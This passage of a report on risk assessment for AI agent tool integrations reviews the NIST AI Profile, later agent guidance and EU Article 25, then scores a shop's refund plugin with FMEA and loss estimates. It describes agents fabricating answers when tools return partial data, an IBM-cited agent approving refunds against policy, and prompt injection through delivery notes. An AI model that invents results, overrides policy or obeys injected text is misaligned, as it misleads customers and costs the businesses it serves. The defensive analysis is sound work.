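Govern 6.2 applies to third-party data or AI systems that a company considers high-risk. If the shop ranked the carrier's plugin as low-risk because it only reads parcel statuses, the shop might never consider these seven actions. Govern 6.2 doesn't cover the shop's own warehouse service, although most of the measures in the table would suit it equally well.

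### Testing for faults and compromised components

MP-5.1-005 suggests role-playing as an attacker, red-teaming or chaos testing to find unforeseen failures. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. *Chaos testing* means injecting faults into a running system or a copy of it. Of the Profile's actions, MP-5.1-005 best fits the experiments on failing tools. However, it requires only one of the three methods, so a company could follow it by hiring people to write hostile prompts, without ever disconnecting a tool. The action is also tagged only Information Security, so a team concerned about accidental faults may overlook it.

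MS-2.6-005 suggests verifying that a system can monitor its own outputs and performance, and can handle, recover from and repair errors when "security anomalies, threats and impacts" are detected. This suits a server crash better than a truncated list, which can go undetected and so never trigger recovery. Recovery tests should therefore include faults that return a success code. They should also check for duplicate side effects.

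The Profile is more specific about attacks. MS-2.7-001 covers the likelihood and size of threats such as backdoors, data breaches and compromised dependencies. A *dependency* is software that another program needs to run, so the altered version of Cline's command-line program would be a compromised dependency for any software that relied on it. The shop could list the packages behind each tool, check them against vulnerability databases and estimate what an attacker could do with the permissions of the account that runs them.

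MG-3.1-002 suggests testing for risks across the whole value chain. Its examples include malware, poisoned data and other weaknesses in software and hardware, along with labour practices, privacy compliance and geopolitical alignment. They don't include accidental faults such as partial results. An engineer can scan a package for malware in minutes, but checking a supplier's labour practices requires documents and interviews, so the shop would have to split this action between several people.

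### Three ways to file one false total

How a company categorizes an incident affects which remedies it considers. Suppose the shop's reporting assistant, like the agent in RetryRealistic, reported revenue of 32,000 because its tool had returned only half of the rows. Three employees could reasonably file this incident under three different risks in the Profile.

| What the employee records | Category | Likely response |
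|---|---|---|
| The symptom: "The assistant stated a false total" | Confabulation | Test the model's answers, or change the model |
| The faulty part: "The sales tool returned half of the rows" | Value Chain and Component Integration | Review the tool and its supplier, and find a fallback |
| A suspected cause: "Someone may have tampered with the sales data" | Information Security | Look for an intruder and replace credentials |

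NIST defines confabulation as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users, and the answer of 32,000 meets that definition. But NIST explains confabulation as a natural result of the way models predict text, and this error came from incomplete data. The model received only half of the rows and added them correctly. If the shop replaced the model, the new one would receive the same incomplete data.

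Component integration describes the fault better, at least if an outside company supplied the sales tool. Information security fits an accident least well, because NIST's definition concerns attacks on the system's availability or on the integrity or confidentiality of training data, code and model weights. It is the right category if an attacker truncated the result. When the shop first learns of the false total, it may not know whether an accident or an attack caused it.

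NIST's tags make this choice matter more. Eighteen actions are tagged for confabulation and 36 for component integration, but none has both tags. An employee who filed the false total under confabulation and looked up the matching actions would find none of the component integration actions. One of the 18 confabulation actions is to check the sources behind an answer (MS-2.5-003), but the figure of 32,000 might well pass that check because it does come from the sales tool. Component integration and information security overlap more, with nine actions tagged for both.

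The choice also affects a company's statistics. Suppose the same sales tool causes 12 false totals in a year, and employees file seven under confabulation, four under component integration and one under information security. In the annual review, only four of the 12 incidents would be attributed to the tool, so the model would look like the larger problem and the tool's estimated failure rate would be a third of the true figure.

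The Profile does not require a single category for each failure. NIST notes that some risks fall into more than one of its suggested groups, and companies may sort them further. Its suggested minimum for an incident report (GV-4.3-002) includes the system or source, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected, but no separate entry for the cause. The shop could add fields for the symptom, the component where the fault began, and the cause, and allow "unknown" for the last two. It could then count the false total as a confabulation when surveying what customers see and as an integration fault when listing what engineers must repair.

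A fault in a shared model is similarly hard to classify. NIST discusses the reuse of a few models in section 2.12, but it lists the risk that those models become single points of failure under Harmful Bias and Homogenization. If the stock agent and the purchasing agent both missed an error because they ran on the same model, the shop could justify putting the failure in either category.

### Procurement, provenance and faults during operation

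One criticism of the Profile is that it covers the purchase of components and the origin of content better than faults in a running system. The distribution of the component integration tag supports this criticism.

| Function | All actions | With the component integration tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 22 | 38% |
| Map | 39 | 5 | 13% |
| Measure | 72 | 3 | 4% |
| Manage | 43 | 6 | 14% |
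| Total | 212 | 36 | 17% |

Most of the tagged actions concern policies, contracts, inventories and plans. Measure is the largest of the four functions, but only three of its actions carry the tag. They cover the wellbeing of workers who see disturbing material, the review of model-written code, and security threats (MS-2.7-001). None of them involves measuring how often a tool times out or returns incomplete data.

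The tags make the gap look somewhat wider than it is, because chaos testing, fallback testing and error recovery have other tags. MS-4.2-002 also suggests evaluating systems in realistic conditions to reveal problems that controlled tests miss.

*Provenance*, the origin and history of a piece of content, receives far more attention. The word occurs in more than 30 of the 212 actions, often alongside watermarks and other ways to show whether an AI system produced an image or text. Parts of this could be useful for tool results. NIST describes trustworthy information as having a clear chain of custody, acknowledging uncertainty and giving some idea of when it may expire. A stock figure that came with its source, its time and the number of warehouses that replied would meet much of that description, and would have prevented the mug order if the host had checked those details. But the actions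 rarely apply provenance to data that passes between two programs.

A comparison with failures from tests and real incidents shows the same imbalance.

| Failure | Closest action | What the action leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor publishes an email plugin | GV-6.1-007: keep a list of approved providers | How to confirm who published a package |
| A thief uses a chat plugin's tokens to export customer records | GV-6.2-003: prepare and rehearse an incident plan | How narrowly to limit each token |
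| A server's maker changes a default without changing the schema | GV-6.1-005: monitor suppliers for anomalies and unauthorised changes | Changes that the maker did authorise |
| A tool returns half of the rows without an error | MP-5.1-005: use red-teaming or chaos testing | Whether to test for silent faults |
| A host repeats a payment after losing the reply | MS-2.6-005: verify recovery from errors | Harm caused by the recovery itself |

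The Profile's actions would have given a company a reasonable starting point for the first two failures, which involved attackers. For the last three, a reader would already have to know about the fault to see that the action applied. The criticism is therefore fair for accidental faults, but less so for attacks. The Profile names prompt injection, malware and compromised dependencies, and MS-2.7-007 suggests red-teaming against prompt injection.

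### The absence of numerical thresholds

The second criticism is that the Profile sets no numerical limits, such as an acceptable rate of wrong answers, a number of test runs or a deadline for repairs. GV-1.3-002 suggests that each organisation set its own minimum performance thresholds and use them when deciding whether to launch a system.

The draft Profile was a little firmer because NIST marked some groups of actions as "foundational", meaning that companies should treat them as the minimum. The final version has no such marks, so one company might test its tools with injected faults every month while another only keeps a list of suppliers, and both could truthfully say that they use the Profile. A customer comparing them would have to ask what each had done.

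### The case for a general document

The best defence of the Profile's lack of numeric thresholds is that no single threshold would suit every use. A tool that suggests gift wrapping can be wrong 1% of the time without much harm, but a refund tool with the same error rate could cost the shop a lot of money. NIST wrote the Profile for all sectors and left each organisation to adapt it to its own goals, resources and tolerance for risk. It also described the science of measuring AI safety as generally immature. Later experiments support that caution. Agents handled partial responses far better in Gupta's tests than in RetryRealistic, but the two studies measured success differently, so a limit based on one would have been little use in the other.

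Still, NIST could have suggested that companies set their own limit for undetected tool faults, without naming a number. GV-1.3-002 comes close, but it is tagged for weapons information, confabulation and dangerous content, so an employee who looked up the actions for component integration would not find it.

The Profile emphasizes provenance heavily because the public working group that advised NIST limited itself to governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mainly address those four subjects, and NIST promised to add risks and actions in future revisions as evidence accumulated. NIST also restricted the Profile to risks for which evidence existed at the time, and most of the experiments on failing tools date from 2026. The limited scope was therefore reasonable in 2024. More than two years later, companies still have to fill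 the gaps themselves, although NIST (2026) has begun more specific work on agents, including a draft classification of attacks on them.

NIST also intended companies to use the Profile with the 2023 framework and its Playbook, and it left out parts of the framework that fall outside the Profile's four subjects. One of these is Measure 2.4, which concerns monitoring the behaviour of an AI system and its components in production. A shop that worked only from the Profile's 212 actions would therefore miss the part of the framework that applies most directly to a stock tool with a missing warehouse.

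## How later guidance and law treat tool integrations

Since NIST published the Profile in July 2024, several bodies have produced guidance or law that affects tool integrations. The most detailed guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is final but advisory. OWASP, a community of software security specialists, released a voluntary list of the ten main risks of agents in December 2025. NIST's own later work on agents consists mainly of plans, early papers and a draft. The only binding text covered here is Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, so none of these documents obliges the shop to do anything in December 2026.

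The table compares them on four points that matter for a failed tool call.

| Document | Status | Accidental faults as well as attacks | Failures during operation | Spread between components | Responsibility of supplier and deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Final advice | Yes, in less detail than attacks | Yes | Yes | Each organisation assigns its own |
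| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Final, voluntary | In part | Yes | Yes | Not one of the ten entries |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Plan | Possibly | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| NIST SP 2400-102 | Draft | No, attacks only | Attacks only | Not a stated subject | Not a stated subject |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Law, not yet applicable | Yes, without naming them | If the supply contract covers them | No | Supplier and provider, but not deployer |

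### The multinational guidance on agents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies sort the risks into five groups: excessive permissions, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the connections between parts, and the difficulty of tracing who or what caused an action. Most of the text concerns attacks, but it also covers accidents. The agencies warn that a single error can cause failures across a whole system, that one agent's invented answer can corrupt the work of others, and that a malfunctioning tool can leak data unnoticed.

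One of their hypothetical scenarios begins with a small flaw in the software that coordinates several agents. The agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks, which multiplies tool calls until the system runs short of resources. Some parts fail, and the agents produce false results that other agents accept. An agent then chooses a malicious or misconfigured tool, which spreads more false information and exposes sensitive data. An investigator who looked only for an intruder might find the bad tool and miss the original flaw.

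The agencies also note that tools may work outside the part of a system that a company monitors, as happened with the timeout in the mug order. They recommend logging which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and what it decided. The record of decisions matters because the models in Zhu and Pu's tests could not find the origin of a failure without it.

The recommendation that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person can conflict with the recommendation that a system keep working in part when some of its functions fail. The stock tool kept working in part but did not mark its total as incomplete, so the agent had no reason to treat the case as uncertain and stop. The guidance would be safer if it also required any system running in a reduced state to label its results as partial.

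The agencies suggest catching wrong answers by checking critical facts against several sources and having redundant agents check each other. Neither measure would have stopped the mug order if the second source or agent had relied on the same stock tool. They also advise validating tool responses, but the stated purpose is to block malicious or unsafe instructions, and a filter built for that would not catch a truncated list of sales.

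NIST defines risk by likelihood and impact. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add reversibility, so a refund and an order lookup can be rated differently even if both are equally likely to go wrong. The agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition issued in July and updated in September, keeps this restriction. Neither edition sets a test for low risk. An agent that spends €2,080 without approval probably would not qualify, and an assistant that reads customers' addresses might not either. Following the advice strictly would prevent many expensive failures, but it would also rule out many of the uses for which companies buy agents.

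The agencies tell organisations to state in their policies who owns each risk and who is legally accountable. They also address each set of measures to developers, vendors or operators, so a shop can see which measures are usually its job. But the guidance does not settle who pays when a carrier's plugin returns an outdated delivery status.

### Looking at the whole system

For problems that arise between components, the agencies recommend *System Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). The analyst starts with the losses a company wants to avoid, maps who or what controls each action and what information each controller receives, and then asks when the action would be unsafe. An order for 260 mugs is safe when stock is low but unsafe when the stock count omits a warehouse. The analyst then asks how the purchasing agent could know that the count was complete, even if every program passes its own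 tests.

A related method, *Causal Analysis using System Theory* (CAST), applies the same approach to past incidents. The agencies recommend both methods for safety and security together, so a team does not have to decide first whether it faces an accident or an attack. That would help with the false revenue total, which three employees could file under three different risks in the Profile. However, both methods require time and trained people, and the guidance contains no worked example for a tool integration.

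### NIST's plans for agent standards

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through CAISI. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says the initiative aims to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. Pillsbury expected it to cover security controls, identity and permissions, how different companies' systems work together, and testing. The tests would include an agent's performance and resilience, so they could cover accidental faults such as timeouts. This list is a law firm's forecast, so companies cannot yet treat it as requirements.

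CAISI also asked the public for information about securing agents, with a deadline of 9 March 2026. According to Pillsbury, the questions covered tool use, connections to other software, human supervision, change management, and the response to "security incidents or unintended outcomes". Unintended outcomes could include accidents, where a failure occurs without an attacker. Whether later guidance covers accidents depends partly on whether respondents sent CAISI evidence about them.

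The work on identity is more specific. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on using existing standards to identify software agents and limit what they may do. The centre invited comments until 2 April 2026, and the paper may lead to a practical demonstration. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October, is the second post in a NIST blog series on the same subject.

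If the shop gave its stock agent and its purchasing agent separate identities, the supplier could tell from its records which one had placed an order. The shop could also cancel one agent's access without disabling the other. This would help protect against stolen credentials and make accidents easier to trace. It would not have prevented the mug order, because the purchasing agent was genuine and had permission to buy mugs.

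In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST also proposed *security-control overlays* for agents, one for single agents and another for groups of agents. An overlay selects and adapts controls from NIST's general catalogue for one kind of system, so a company doesn't have to search the whole catalogue. The overlays would be easier to apply than the Profile's 212 actions, but the catalogue mainly covers security and privacy.

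### The draft classification of attacks

On 9 November 2026, NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), as draft SP 2400-102. The draft is open for public comment until 18 December and may change afterwards. NIST announced it as a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report, using the term that replaces "artificial intelligence (AI)" in its late-2026 documents. The draft is not limited to machines that surpass people, since its official keywords include "large language model" and "chatbot".

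The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and ways to reduce the harm these attacks cause. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has a general index of attacks and a new index for attacks on agents, which lets other documents refer to a particular attack precisely.

The index could help two companies discuss the same incident. If a hostile delivery note caused the shop's assistant to issue refunds, the shop and its model provider could cite the same entry and avoid arguing over terms. Vassilev, who co-wrote the draft, gave similar reasons for the index in the 2025 edition. He expected such references to help companies build products that check compliance and universities design courses.

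A company that wants a finished document can use the earlier edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025, which is a set of voluntary guidelines. That edition already covered agents, indirect prompt injection and attacks through suppliers, so the draft extends existing security work.

Neither edition is designed to classify the mug order, because a timeout has no attacker whose goal, capability or level of knowledge could be recorded. If the shop used only this taxonomy for its incident reports, its annual figures would leave out most of the faults that Taraghi and colleagues found in MCP software, so it would need a second list for accidents.

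### OWASP's list of agent risks

OWASP published its list on 9 December 2025. In the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), the project's leaders credit hundreds of contributors and describe the list as a response to incidents. Three of the ten entries apply most directly to tool integrations.

**Tool misuse** (ASI02) means that an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes it to ambiguous prompts, excessive permissions and poisoned inputs, and the first two don't require an attacker. The €60 refund for a broken €20 mug would fit here, because the agent called a working tool with the wrong amount. The order for 260 mugs fits less well, because the tool gave the agent misleading stock information and the order was sensible given that information.

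**Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities** (ASI04) concern compromised tools and other components. OWASP's announcement emphasises parts that an agent connects to while it is running, such as MCP servers. This improves on section 2.12 of the Profile, where most examples are things a company can examine before use. The impostor's email plugin clearly belongs here. A case like GitHub's server, where an honest maker changed a default, is harder to place because nobody compromised anything.

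**Cascading failures** (ASI08) are faults that spread, whatever started them. As SC Media reports, OWASP describes an initial defect that grows into system-wide harm, with signs such as rapid propagation and spread from one customer's environment to another's. Adversa AI, a security company that has analysed the entry, includes invented answers, corrupted tools and malicious input among the possible starting points. The mug order fits this definition, but it would not have shown the signs OWASP describes. One wrong figure passed through two agents and produced one ordinary-looking order, so an alarm set for sudden bursts of activity would not have gone off.

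These entries overlap, and a company that files each incident under only one of them will have the same difficulty as with the Profile. "Cascading failure", for example, describes how the harm spread but does not identify which component to repair.

The list is more useful for prompting discussion than for judging how common each risk is. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example for six of the ten entries, but none for cascading failures, and they give no rates. The list's agreement with NIST's draft is also weaker support than it may appear, because Vassilev both wrote for NIST and served on OWASP's review board.

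### Article 25 and the suppliers of tools

Article 25 of the EU AI Act instead regulates what companies owe each other. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system or puts its name on it, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Most of the duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as systems that screen job applicants and certain safety components of products. The shop's support assistant and stock agent would probably not be high-risk.

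Suppose instead that the shop buys an agent that screens applicants. The software company that makes the agent is the provider, the shop is the deployer, and a third company, whose tool the agent uses to look up qualifications, is a supplier. If the tool returns only half of an applicant's certificates, the agent may reject someone who is qualified.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider and the supplier to make a written agreement. According to the consolidated text in *Article 25*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The requirement covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes, so it applies to plugin makers. NIST can only encourage companies to question plugin makers.

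The article neither mentions nor excludes accidental faults. The agreement has to support compliance with all the relevant rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists poor accuracy and robustness among the risks those rules address, along with attacks. The software company could therefore reasonably ask the tool's maker how the tool reports missing records and how much notice the maker gives before changing a default.

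Article 25(4) does not list such questions. Article 25(2) sets a more explicit duty, which applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to rank applicants. The company that makes the change becomes the provider, and the original provider must cooperate with it, hand over technical documentation and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

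The July amendment added the phrase about failure modes to Article 25(2) but not to the paragraph on tool suppliers. A provider that wants a list of a tool's known failures should therefore require one in the contract. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts, and a clause on failure modes would be a useful addition.

Article 25(4) also exempts free and open-source tools that their makers offer to the public, although general-purpose AI models remain covered. The exemption spares volunteers from negotiating with every company that downloads their work. It also means the duty does not apply to many MCP servers, including servers like those in the bug study by Taraghi and colleagues. The software company would still have to meet the Act's requirements for its own product but could not use Article 25(4) to demand help from the tool's maker, so it would have to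 test the tool itself or pay someone to support it.

The Act's fixed roles also cause difficulty. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a European research centre on regulation, notes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's categories suggest. The qualifications tool may depend on a database from a fourth company, and the agreement between the software company and the tool's maker does not necessarily bind that company. The shop is not a party to the agreement either, so if it wants notice when the tool fails, it needs its own contract with the software company.

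### When Article 25 will apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Article 25 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the one that screens applicants. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected to regulated products.

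Systems already on the market before the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 25 does not say whether connecting a new tool counts as a significant change. The question is even harder for hosted tools, because their makers can change how they behave while the provider's own software stays the same.

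The amendment also makes breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines. The new clause refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". CERRE treats suppliers of inputs as separate from operators, so it is uncertain whether the clause applies to a company that supplies only a tool. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 could clarify this before the duties begin.

### Security controls and the remaining gaps

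The later documents fill some of the Profile's gaps, mostly where security and reliability overlap. The Profile suggests preparing for incidents involving third parties but does not specify how narrow a credential should be. The multinational guidance recommends limiting access to the resources, operations and time that a task needs, with credentials that expire when the task ends. Such limits would have shortened the time a thief could use Drift's tokens. They would also reduce the damage from an honest mistake.

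The guidance recommends an approved list of tools and versions for tools whose defaults change. Like version pinning, such a list cannot prevent changes to a service that another company hosts.

The gap remains widest for repeated actions and incomplete data. The agencies advise checking that messages between components are fresh, which could stop an attacker from replaying an old payment request and might also reject a request that the network delivers twice. But if the host writes a new request after a timeout, that request passes the check and the shop pays the supplier twice. The remedy is an idempotency key, which the guidance does not mention.

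Incomplete data passes security checks for a similar reason. The stock tool was on the approved list, the purchasing agent used its own identity, the order was within the agent's permissions, and nobody had altered a message. A company could apply all of those controls correctly and still receive 260 mugs it did not need, because none of them tests whether the stock count included both warehouses.

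Security agencies and security specialists wrote most of these documents, and engineers already have separate advice on reliability, such as Google's and AWS's recommendations on retries. That is a fair defence of what the documents leave out. But if a company gives its security team sole charge of agent risk, that team may never read the advice on retries. The shop would do better to have the engineers who run its stock service review the same list of tools, with authority to block an integration that cannot report missing data.

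## Carrying out a risk assessment of a tool integration

Suppose the shop wants its support assistant, which already looks up orders, to issue refunds through another company's plugin. The shop and its figures are invented, but PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business now sells agents that process refunds. Digital Today quotes an IBM executive describing a customer-service agent that approved refunds by itself without following its company's refund policy.

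### What the agent can reach

The assessment starts with an inventory of components, much as NIST suggests recording what a system depends on.

| Component | Data in and out | Permissions | Side effects | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | In: customers' messages and tool results. Out: answers and tool calls | Holds the credentials for every tool | Sends messages to customers | The shop's support engineers |
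| Model | In: instructions, schemas, conversation and results. Out: tool calls and draft answers | None of its own | None of its own | The model's provider |
| Order tool | In: an order number. Out: items, prices and the delivery note | Read any order | None | The shop's order team |
| Carrier's server | In: a tracking number. Out: a delivery status | Read parcel statuses | None | The parcel carrier |
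| Refund plugin | In: an order number and an amount. Out: a confirmation | Refund any order up to its total | Moves money | The plugin's maker |

Each outside component also needs a named employee at the shop who can disconnect it. For the refund plugin, that might be the finance manager.

The inventory already shows two problems. The plugin can refund any order, although the agent only needs to refund the current customer's. The model can trigger payments, and its input includes delivery notes that customers write.

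OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. By these criteria the order tool is low or medium risk, because it only reads data, and the refund plugin is high risk.

### Six ways it can fail

| Failure mode | Cause | Consequence | Existing check | Fallback |
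|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order tool returns only some of the items | It cuts off long records | The agent tells a customer that the order contained no mug | Schema validation, which a short list passes | An employee opens the full order |
| The order tool refuses access | A credential has expired | The agent cannot answer, or makes up an answer | Error flag and an alert to engineers | An employee takes over the conversation |
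| The plugin pays twice | A confirmation gets lost and the host sends a new request | The shop loses the second payment | Monthly accounts | The finance team asks for the money back |
| The agent refunds the wrong item | The model misreads the customer's message | The customer gets too much or too little | The refund cannot exceed the order total | An employee corrects the difference |
| The carrier's server returns an old status | Its copy of the data has stopped updating | The agent refunds a parcel that has arrived | None | An employee telephones the carrier |
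| The agent obeys hostile text in a delivery note | The host passes the note to the model | The shop pays a thief | The refund cannot exceed the order total | An engineer disables the plugin |

Only the expired credential has a check that is likely to reveal the problem before it affects anyone. The order-total limit caps the loss from each refund but does not detect an incorrect refund.

Most of the fallbacks rely on employees, so the shop must have enough employees available. From 1 January 2027, a business serving customers in California must try to connect them to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

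### Failure mode and effects analysis

The table is the first half of a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a method for identifying how each part of a system could fail, and with what effects, before it fails. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) recounts that the method dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies it to AI and includes timeouts and schema changes among the failure modes.

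The second half is scoring. The team gives each failure mode three ratings from 1 to 10:

- **Severity (S):** how bad the consequence is, with 10 the worst.
- **Occurrence (O):** how often the cause arises, with 10 the most frequent.
- **Detection (D):** how hard the failure is to catch in time, with 10 for one that the existing checks would almost certainly miss.

The *risk priority number* (RPN) is the product of the three ratings, S × O × D, and ranges from 1 to 1,000. Traditionally, teams address the highest numbers first.

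The ratings below are assumptions, as they would be for any shop that has not yet launched its agent.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order tool returns only some of the items | 4: an employee can correct the answer | 7: it happens every day | 8: the result looks valid | 4 × 7 × 8 = 224 |
| The plugin pays twice | 7: the shop may never recover the money | 4: it happens a few times a month | 7: only the monthly accounts reveal it | 7 × 4 × 7 = 196 |

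By this measure, the shop should fix the incomplete records first.

FMEA can miss combinations of failures because it examines one component and one failure at a time. The double payment occurs only when a confirmation is lost and the request is repeated, so a team that examined the plugin and the host separately might not list it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts FMEA with methods that start from an unwanted event and work backwards.

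### The objection to multiplying ranks

The ratings are only ranks, so the difference between 224 and 196 is less meaningful than it looks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, argues that multiplication makes sense only for quantities with equal steps and a true zero, such as euros. He also points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products, so very different problems can share a number.

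In a manufacturing example from Quality Digest (2020), a defect that can kill a customer but rarely escapes inspection (10 × 8 × 3) has the same RPN, 240, as a minor annoyance that inspection almost never catches (3 × 8 × 10).

The car industry has moved away from the number. A 2008 manual from its US trade group, AIAG (2008), already advised against using the RPN as the main way to assess risk. In the later handbook that AIAG wrote with its German counterpart, a rating called *action priority* replaces it, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The team looks up its three ratings in a table and finds a priority of high, medium or low. Severity counts most and detection least. The part of the table for failures that are hard to detect (D of 7 to 10) looks like this:

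| Occurrence | Severity 4–6 | Severity 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High |
| 6–7 | Medium | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Medium |
| 1 | Low | Low |

The double payment is now a high priority and the incomplete record a medium one, which reverses their RPN ranking. A high priority means the team must either improve the safeguards or write down why the existing ones are enough.

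Action priority avoids the faulty arithmetic, but the ratings still depend on judgement. If the shop rated the occurrence of double payments at 3 instead of 4, both failures would be medium priority. *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022) also warns that action priority ranks actions and does not measure the level of risk.

The low weight on detection is a particular drawback for tool integrations. Suppose the order tool reports how many items an order contains, and the host rejects any shorter list. The detection rating for incomplete records might improve from 8 to 2, and the RPN would fall from 224 to 56, but the action priority would remain medium. The table gives more weight to preventing a fault than to catching it, which is sensible in a factory. But if another company runs the tool, the shop may be unable to prevent the fault,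 and a check in the host may be the best remedy.

There is also little evidence that FMEA finds the right problems. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with direct observation, other professionals' views and reported incidents. They concluded that hospitals should not rely on FMEA alone to decide which safety problems to tackle first. The shop can still use FMEA to make sure someone has considered every component, but it needs another method to decide how much a safeguard is worth.

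### Estimating the loss in euros

Unlike ranks, frequencies and costs can be multiplied. The calculation needs the following inputs, most of them invented.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookups per day | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Lookups with a fault | 0.5% | Assumed |
| Faulty lookups per conversation | No more than one | Assumed |
| Faults that lead to a false answer | 38.3% for partial data, 15.3% for denied permission | Published test results |
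| Cost of a false answer in staff time and goodwill | €5 | Assumed |
| False answers that lead to a wrong refund | 20% | Assumed |
| Average loss from a wrong refund | €40 | Assumed |

The two percentages in the fourth row are the fabrication rates from RetryRealistic. The number of false answers per day is then:

```text
Faulty lookups:             10,000 × 0.005 = 50
If all return partial data:     50 × 0.383 = 19.15, or about 19
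If all are denied permission:   50 × 0.153 = 7.65, or about 8
```

At €5 each, the false answers cost about €96 a day with partial data and €38 with denied permission. This loss comes from the order tool, so the shop bears it whether or not it adopts the refund plugin. The €5 average may be too low, because a rare case can be expensive. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts and regulators are holding businesses responsible for policies their chatbots invented.

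The wrong refunds are a risk added by the plugin. Partial data would lead to 3.83 wrong refunds a day (19.15 × 0.2), costing about €153, and denied permission would lead to 1.53 a day, costing about €61.

This suggests that the order tool should return an error whenever it cannot return a complete record. However, at the tests' rates of honest failure, about 39 customers a day would then need an employee's help, compared with 11 if the tool returned partial data.

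### Why test rates are not field rates

The figure of 19 false answers is only an illustration, because the true rate at the shop could be lower or higher. It could be lower because Kaynar and colleagues chose which call would fail in each test task, and the task usually depended on the data from that call. At the shop, many truncated records would be missing something the customer never asked about. The rate could be higher because every test task had another route to the answer, while the shop's agent has only one source for an order's contents.

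The rates also describe whole runs, not single calls. In 118 of the 2,100 runs meant to include a fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. The published percentages still count those runs, whereas the shop's calculation starts from lookups that have already gone wrong. If a conversation needs several lookups, the chance of at least one uncaught fault rises with each one.

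The shop can replace the published rates with its own by injecting faults into a copy of its system and replaying a few hundred real questions. It should also measure the true fault rate by comparing a random sample of results with the order database over several weeks.

### Varying the uncertain inputs

A *sensitivity analysis* changes one input at a time to find which ones affect the result most. The base case here assumes that every fault returns partial data.

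| Input changed | False answers per day | Wrong refunds per day | Loss from wrong refunds per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 19.2 | 3.8 | €153 |
| Fault rate of 0.1% | 3.8 | 0.8 | €31 |
| Fault rate of 2% | 76.6 | 15.3 | €613 |
| 27.2% of faults lead to a false answer (best model tested) | 13.6 | 2.7 | €109 |
| 32.1% do so (with the monitor) | 16.1 | 3.2 | €128 |
| 52% do so (without written reasoning) | 26.0 | 5.2 | €208 |
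| 5% of false answers lead to a wrong refund | 19.2 | 1.0 | €38 |
| 50% do so | 19.2 | 9.6 | €383 |

The loss varies by a factor of about two, from €109 to €208, across the published rates for partial data. It varies by a factor of 20 across the assumed fault rates, because the shop has little idea what its fault rate is. The shop should therefore measure faults before debating which model fabricates least.

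The uncertainties also compound. If the fault rate is 0.1%, every fault is a permission denial, and 5% of false answers lead to a wrong refund, the plugin loses about €3 a day. If the fault rate is 2%, the fabrication rate is 52%, and half of false answers lead to a wrong refund, it loses €2,080 a day. Reporting only the base case of €153 would hide this range.

### From the estimate to a decision

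The shop has four options. Assume that it issues 200 refunds a day and that issuing one by hand costs €2 in staff time.

- **Deploy the plugin without limits.** The agent issues all 200 refunds, which saves €400 a day.
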